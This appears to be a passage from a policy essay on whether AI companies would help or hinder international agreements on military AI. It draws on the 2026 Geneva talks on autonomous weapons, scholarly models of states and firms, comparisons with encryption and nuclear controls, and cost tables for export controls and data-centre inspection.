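The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules. The United States argued that the law of war already provides a framework, and it preferred voluntary norms or guidelines. Russia argued that existing law was enough and raised procedural objections, one of which held up the agenda on the first day. In a 2024 paper, Russia had insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Le Poidevin reported that India and Turkey supported the American preference for guidelines.

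Supporters of a treaty could now pursue it outside the CCW. The General Assembly can decide without consensus, and states negotiated the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the UN. Before the November conference, most states still preferred the CCW, partly because it includes the main military powers. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty made elsewhere, but neither would have to join it.

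### Were states or companies the obstacle?

The public evidence suggests that states, above all Russia and the United States, were responsible for the deletions. Diplomats described the deletions to reporters, and Løvold traced the final changes almost hour by hour. None of these accounts mentions a company that asked for the deletions.

Russia's role is especially hard to explain by commercial pressure on Washington. Under the consensus rule, one country's objection was enough to block a decision, and Russia made the final objections. Even if every American AI company had asked its government to support a treaty, and the government had agreed, Russia could still have stopped the negotiations.

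The REAIM summits are a better test of companies' influence in Washington, because no state could veto the documents. The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts under President Biden and refused the 2026 text under President Trump, while its main AI suppliers stayed largely the same. Several suppliers had loosened their own limits on military work by then, which perhaps made them less likely to object to the refusal, but the 2026 text required so little of them that they had little reason to oppose it. The change of government is a simpler explanation for the refusal than company influence.

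The lack of evidence against companies does little to show that they had no effect on the talks. A company that wanted to influence the American position would talk to the Pentagon or the White House, not to diplomats in Geneva. Musk and Luckey help to lead a Pentagon project on autonomous weapons, so they can give advice without answering a UN questionnaire, though Gault does not link them to the American position in the treaty talks. Conversations with officials would leave fewer traces than the software companies' campaign of the 1990s, which needed votes in Congress and so took place largely in public.

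Companies that oppose a treaty also have little reason to say so while two governments are already blocking it. Speaking out could upset their staff and customers, and it would change nothing. A company's silence could therefore reflect support, opposition or indifference.

Companies that supported rules could have done more. Reports from Geneva in November 2026 quoted Max Tegmark, the machine learning researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, but no head of an AI company. In 1997 chemical executives gave the Senate a commercial reason to approve a weapons treaty, but AI executives have not made a comparable public effort for a treaty on autonomous weapons since the letters and pledge of 2015 to 2018. Their support might have helped the treaty's supporters in Washington, though it probably would not have changed Russia's position.

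## Would AI companies support or weaken agreements on military AI?

AI companies said almost nothing while states argued over autonomous weapons in Geneva, so the talks gave little idea of what the companies would do if a strong agreement came close. Scholars have tried to work this out from the history of earlier technologies. Jade Leung did so in 2019, early enough that her predictions can be checked against later events.

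### Leung's model

Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), compared the American histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She called each a "strategic general purpose technology", meaning one with many uses that could create great wealth and substantially affect national security. In her model, the state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers, firms want profit, and researchers want to do research.

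Power shifts between them as the technology matures:

- **Emergence:** The state pays for most research, because the results are too uncertain for private investors.
- **Commercialisation:** Firms turn the research into products, outspend the state and sell abroad, and armed forces begin to want what they make.
- **Contestation:** A few large firms dominate the market and the state tries to control them, often after an accident or misuse has alarmed the public.

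By the last phase, the state depends on firms for military technology but also fears they will sell it to enemies, so it can value a company as a supplier and regulate it at the same time.

Cryptography fits this pattern. Leung describes how, after most export controls ended, the dispute shifted to whether police and intelligence agencies could read encrypted data. Consumer companies such as Apple and Google resisted in public, but less visible network operators and service providers often cooperated. According to a Reuters report that she cites, RSA, which owned the two encryption methods approved for easier export in 1992, accepted $10 million from the NSA to make a weak random number generator the default in its products. A weak generator makes encryption keys easier to guess. The government also reportedly threatened Yahoo with fines of $250,000 a day if it refused to join an NSA programme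 that collected users' data.

Leung's three cases are a weak test of her model because she refined it while studying them, and all three are American. She found only patchy support for her expectation that the public and researchers would turn against firms that sold to the state. Aerospace companies, which depended on government contracts, faced no such backlash.

### Her predictions and what followed

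Leung expected the US government to restrict AI exports to China, companies and researchers to object, and the restrictions to have limited success with software. The government did impose controls, but mostly on chips, which are much harder to copy than software. Companies also disagreed about the controls. Leung's model treats firms as a single actor that wants to sell worldwide, so it cannot explain why Anthropic wanted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales.

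Leung also predicted that AI companies would split over military work, with traditional contractors such as Raytheon and Booz Allen Hamilton cooperating even if a few famous companies refused. By 2025 the famous companies were cooperating too, and the 2026 dispute was over the terms of the work. She was right that the industry would not refuse as a whole, but she underestimated how far its best-known companies would change their minds.

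Her prediction that researchers would lose influence has held up well. In 2018 Amazon and Microsoft had already rejected employees' demands to stop supplying the US immigration authorities. In 2026 employees of several AI companies filed court briefs in support of Anthropic, while their employers kept supplying the Pentagon.

Leung warned that rivalry with China might let the state direct its AI companies more successfully than the historical cases suggested. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models support her warning. Her model covers a state's relations with its own firms, not treaties, but it implies that the more a company depends on its government's contracts and permissions, the less likely it is to campaign against that government's position on an agreement, whether the government supports or opposes it.

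### RAND's four comparisons

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with four technologies that people had already proposed as models for governing it. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested an international body for AI like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
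|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling | No | No |
| Physical items to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The column on genetic engineering describes the 1970s and leaves out biological weapons, which Vermeer treats as a separate subject.

Vermeer thinks the right model for governing AI depends on how the technology develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear controls offer useful lessons. If the risks are small, private bodies could set most of the rules, as they do for the internet. If AI is both dangerous and cheap to build, he recommends cooperation between governments and researchers, as in genetic engineering, and warns against copying encryption controls.

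Vermeer gives two reasons for the warning. Governments struggle to stop the spread of anything people can copy, including software and model weights. The encryption controls also put national security in conflict with the success of American companies, although he regards economic strength as part of national security. He believes the policy worked while academics accepted the NSA's concerns and failed after companies felt excluded from decisions. The early agreement meant less than this suggests, because the NSA asked scientists for so few changes that they had little to object to.

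By late 2026, AI fitted two of his scenarios at once. Training the most advanced models was expensive and needed equipment that governments could find, but anyone with enough computers could run a published model. The nuclear comparison is also a poor guide to companies' behaviour, because private firms had little part in making nuclear rules.

### How AI differs from encryption

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) present encryption as a warning to countries that want to control frontier AI. They write that controls on encryption failed because academic papers and open-source software spread the knowledge while industry pressed for repeal. They expect open-weight models and the movement of skilled researchers to undermine controls on AI in the same way. "Failed" is too strong, since the National Research Council found in 1996 that the controls had slowed the use of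 encryption worldwide. AI also differs from encryption in ways that change what companies can do and what they have to lose.

Philip Zimmermann could write the encryption program PGP on his own, but a cluster of 100,000 AI processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs as much as 180 megawatts of electricity. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, so the two governments could control most of it if they agreed.

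That advantage shrinks with time. Better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so a task that takes 8,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years. A limit on computing would have to keep falling to have the same effect.

In the 1990s, the software companies sold mainly to civilians, and the NSA was their chief opponent. AI companies now sell to the Pentagon, which gives them a reason to avoid offending it.

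Military contracts also make AI companies' civilian work look more threatening abroad. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues that governments fear a rival's technology more when they cannot tell its civilian uses from its military ones. Telling them apart is harder if the rival state directs its companies, or if its civilian and military industries work closely together. Kot uses this idea to explain why Washington moved from blocking military customers in China to restricting the whole country. China is Kot's only case, but the same reasoning applies to the United States. Each Pentagon contract gives Beijing another reason to regard an American data centre as a military site, so companies can make an agreement harder to reach even if they never lobby against it.

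The June 2026 directive showed that access to a hosted model can be cut off long after the sale. But customers who fear losing a service look for another, and Woodward and Rogoyski give satellite navigation as an example. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite systems. Developers of hosted models would lose business if foreign customers reacted to AI controls in the same way, so they have an interest in international rules that set out when a government may cut off access.

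Governments cannot recall an open-weight model once it is published, and such models are improving. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. It did not manage to run code of its choice using any of them, while the best closed models did so with about 20. It broke through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The evaluators had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, but Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attacking.

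Later that month, amid reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and others published a statement defending open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week. Both sides made security arguments that suited their business. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to free alternatives.

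### Who gains and who loses

The table shows how four kinds of agreement would probably affect companies' income. Export controls have two rows because controls on chips and on models would affect different companies. "Closed developers" are general-purpose AI companies that sell access to models they host. Some companies belong in more than one column, including OpenAI, which has also published open weights.

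| Agreement | Chip makers | Closed developers | Open-weight developers | Defence AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Little effect | Small loss, or a gain for those that already refuse such work | Little effect | Loss if it bans their products |
| Human control of nuclear launch | None | None | None | Small loss if it covers warning systems |
| Common export controls on chips | Large loss | Gain | Gain in America, loss in China | Small gain |
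| Common export controls on models | Small loss | Mixed | Large loss | Mixed |
| Inspection of data centres | Mixed | Loss | Loss for the largest | Loss |

#### Limits on autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind armies, so Nvidia could go on selling the same chips to the same civilian customers. For developers of closed models, the effect would depend on their contracts. The Pentagon wants suppliers to accept all lawful uses, but that requirement would no longer cover fully autonomous attacks if the United States joined a treaty that made them unlawful. As with the level playing field in the encryption debate, a common rule would let Anthropic keep its limit on such weapons without losing work to a less scrupulous competitor, though its dispute over surveillance would remain.

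Defence AI firms have more at stake. The two-tier scheme discussed in Geneva would ban some systems and restrict others. A firm whose main product was banned would have good reason to oppose the treaty. A firm whose product was only restricted could accept it, and might gain if smaller rivals could not afford the required testing. Defence firms are therefore more likely to argue about how the treaty defines each tier than about whether there should be a treaty.

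#### Human control of nuclear launch decisions

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Companies would lose almost no revenue by supporting a formal agreement on this, because there is hardly any market for software that launches nuclear missiles by itself. Their support would therefore reveal as little about them as the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons did.

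Companies would have a commercial stake in an agreement requiring human control of nuclear launches if it also covered software that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response. A person may formally make the decision but still rely on a program's judgment in the few minutes available. Suppliers of warning systems would prefer a rule about who gives the order to a stricter one that limits what the software may tell that person. Companies could help by explaining how their systems fail, but they could not prove that a foreign army was complying, since no nuclear power is likely to open its launch systems to inspectors.

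#### Common export controls

A company restricted at home often wants its foreign competitors restricted too, as American makers of chipmaking machines did in 2022. Nvidia lacks this incentive because American law already covers most advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and its main Chinese competitor, Huawei, would be outside any agreement aimed at China. Nvidia would gain nothing from wider controls to offset its lost sales, so it will probably keep pushing for repeal of the American ones. Developers of closed AI models would gain from wider controls because they compete with Chinese laboratories and need scarce chips.

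Controls on models would divide the industry differently, between closed and open-weight developers. Closed developers would have to check who their customers were and would lose some foreign income. They could accept this more easily if the agreement replaced sudden government orders with published criteria and also covered open weights. Open-weight developers cannot check who downloads a model, so a licence requirement would effectively ban them from publishing. An agreement without China would also leave Kimi K3 and its successors available everywhere. American open-weight developers could then argue, as encryption companies did in the 1990s, that controls achieve little when foreign equivalents are available.

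Either kind of control would keep technology from other countries' armies without limiting what the members' own armies did with it.

#### Inspection of data centres

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, has published one of the most detailed plans for inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The plan is meant to prevent AI that far surpasses humans, not to limit armies, but any agreement that relied on monitoring large AI models would need similar methods.

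The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². It would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers could build reliable monitoring into the hardware.

The coalition would have to watch both small and large sites. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion simple 8-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴, the higher limit, in under three hours, so inspectors who visited once a year could easily miss a banned run.

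Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the plan would impose costs on industry. Closed developers would face a danger similar to the one drug companies feared, because a thief who copied a model's weights would have the product itself, just as a thief who took a sample of a valuable microbe would. Inspectors who only measured how chips were working would not necessarily need to see the weights, but developers would have to trust them enough to let them into the building.

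The plan would also have made some open-weight models illegal. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted computing, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used about five times. Defence firms and their governments would resist inspections of classified sites. Chip makers would lose sales if developers could not train larger models, but they might regain some in China, since the US government would have less reason to block exports to a site under inspection.

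Measuring computation would reveal little about its purpose. The same chips can run a translation service or a program that selects targets, and a drone may need only a small model. Inspection could therefore help enforce a limit on model size, but it would not show whether an army was obeying a rule about how it may use models.

### The case that companies would help

Developers of closed models earn so little from military work that a single mistaken attack by an autonomous weapon could harm a supplier more than losing a Pentagon contract. These companies also know how unreliable their systems are, and Anthropic accepted heavy penalties rather than drop its limit on fully autonomous weapons. A treaty would spare other companies the choice between penalties and dropping such limits. The American chemical industry supported a ban on chemical weapons in similar circumstances, when it had no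 military sales to lose and a reputation to repair.

But US presidents also wanted the treaty that the chemical companies supported, and the companies faced trade penalties if the United States stayed out. The Geneva talks have produced no such penalty, and Washington opposes binding rules. AI companies would have to persuade a government that is also their customer and regulator, and that has already shown it may punish a supplier that refuses its terms. Anthropic fought for the right to limit how its own product was used, a much smaller undertaking than campaigning for a treaty.

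This reply is convincing as long as the American government opposes a treaty, but it would be much weaker under a president who wanted one. Companies that now keep quiet to protect their contracts would then have the same reason to support an agreement, and their engineers could help write rules that armies could follow.

### The case that companies would hinder

Military work could become more valuable as armies adopt AI, and a company with a large military business has revenue to protect. It could weaken a treaty without openly opposing it, by using its role as a technical adviser to seek definitions and tests that suit its products. It could also argue that China would cheat, which outsiders could hardly disprove without inspections.

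Closed developers are still far from relying on governments for most of their revenue. Palantir earned 55 per cent of its revenue from governments in 2024. Given its other income in early 2026, Anthropic would have needed about $17 billion a year from governments to reach the same share, some 170 times the yearly value of its Pentagon contract. Defence AI firms already rely mainly on governments, but they are only part of the industry. Russia and the United States weakened the Geneva text without any visible help from companies.

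Disagreement within the industry also offers some protection, because officials could check Nvidia's claims about chip controls against Anthropic's, and OpenAI's claims about open weights against Meta's. Such checks would be hardest for an agreement to inspect data centres, because closed developers, cloud companies and defence firms all have secrets to keep from inspectors. A chip maker hoping to sell to inspected sites in China would have the best commercial reason to contradict them.
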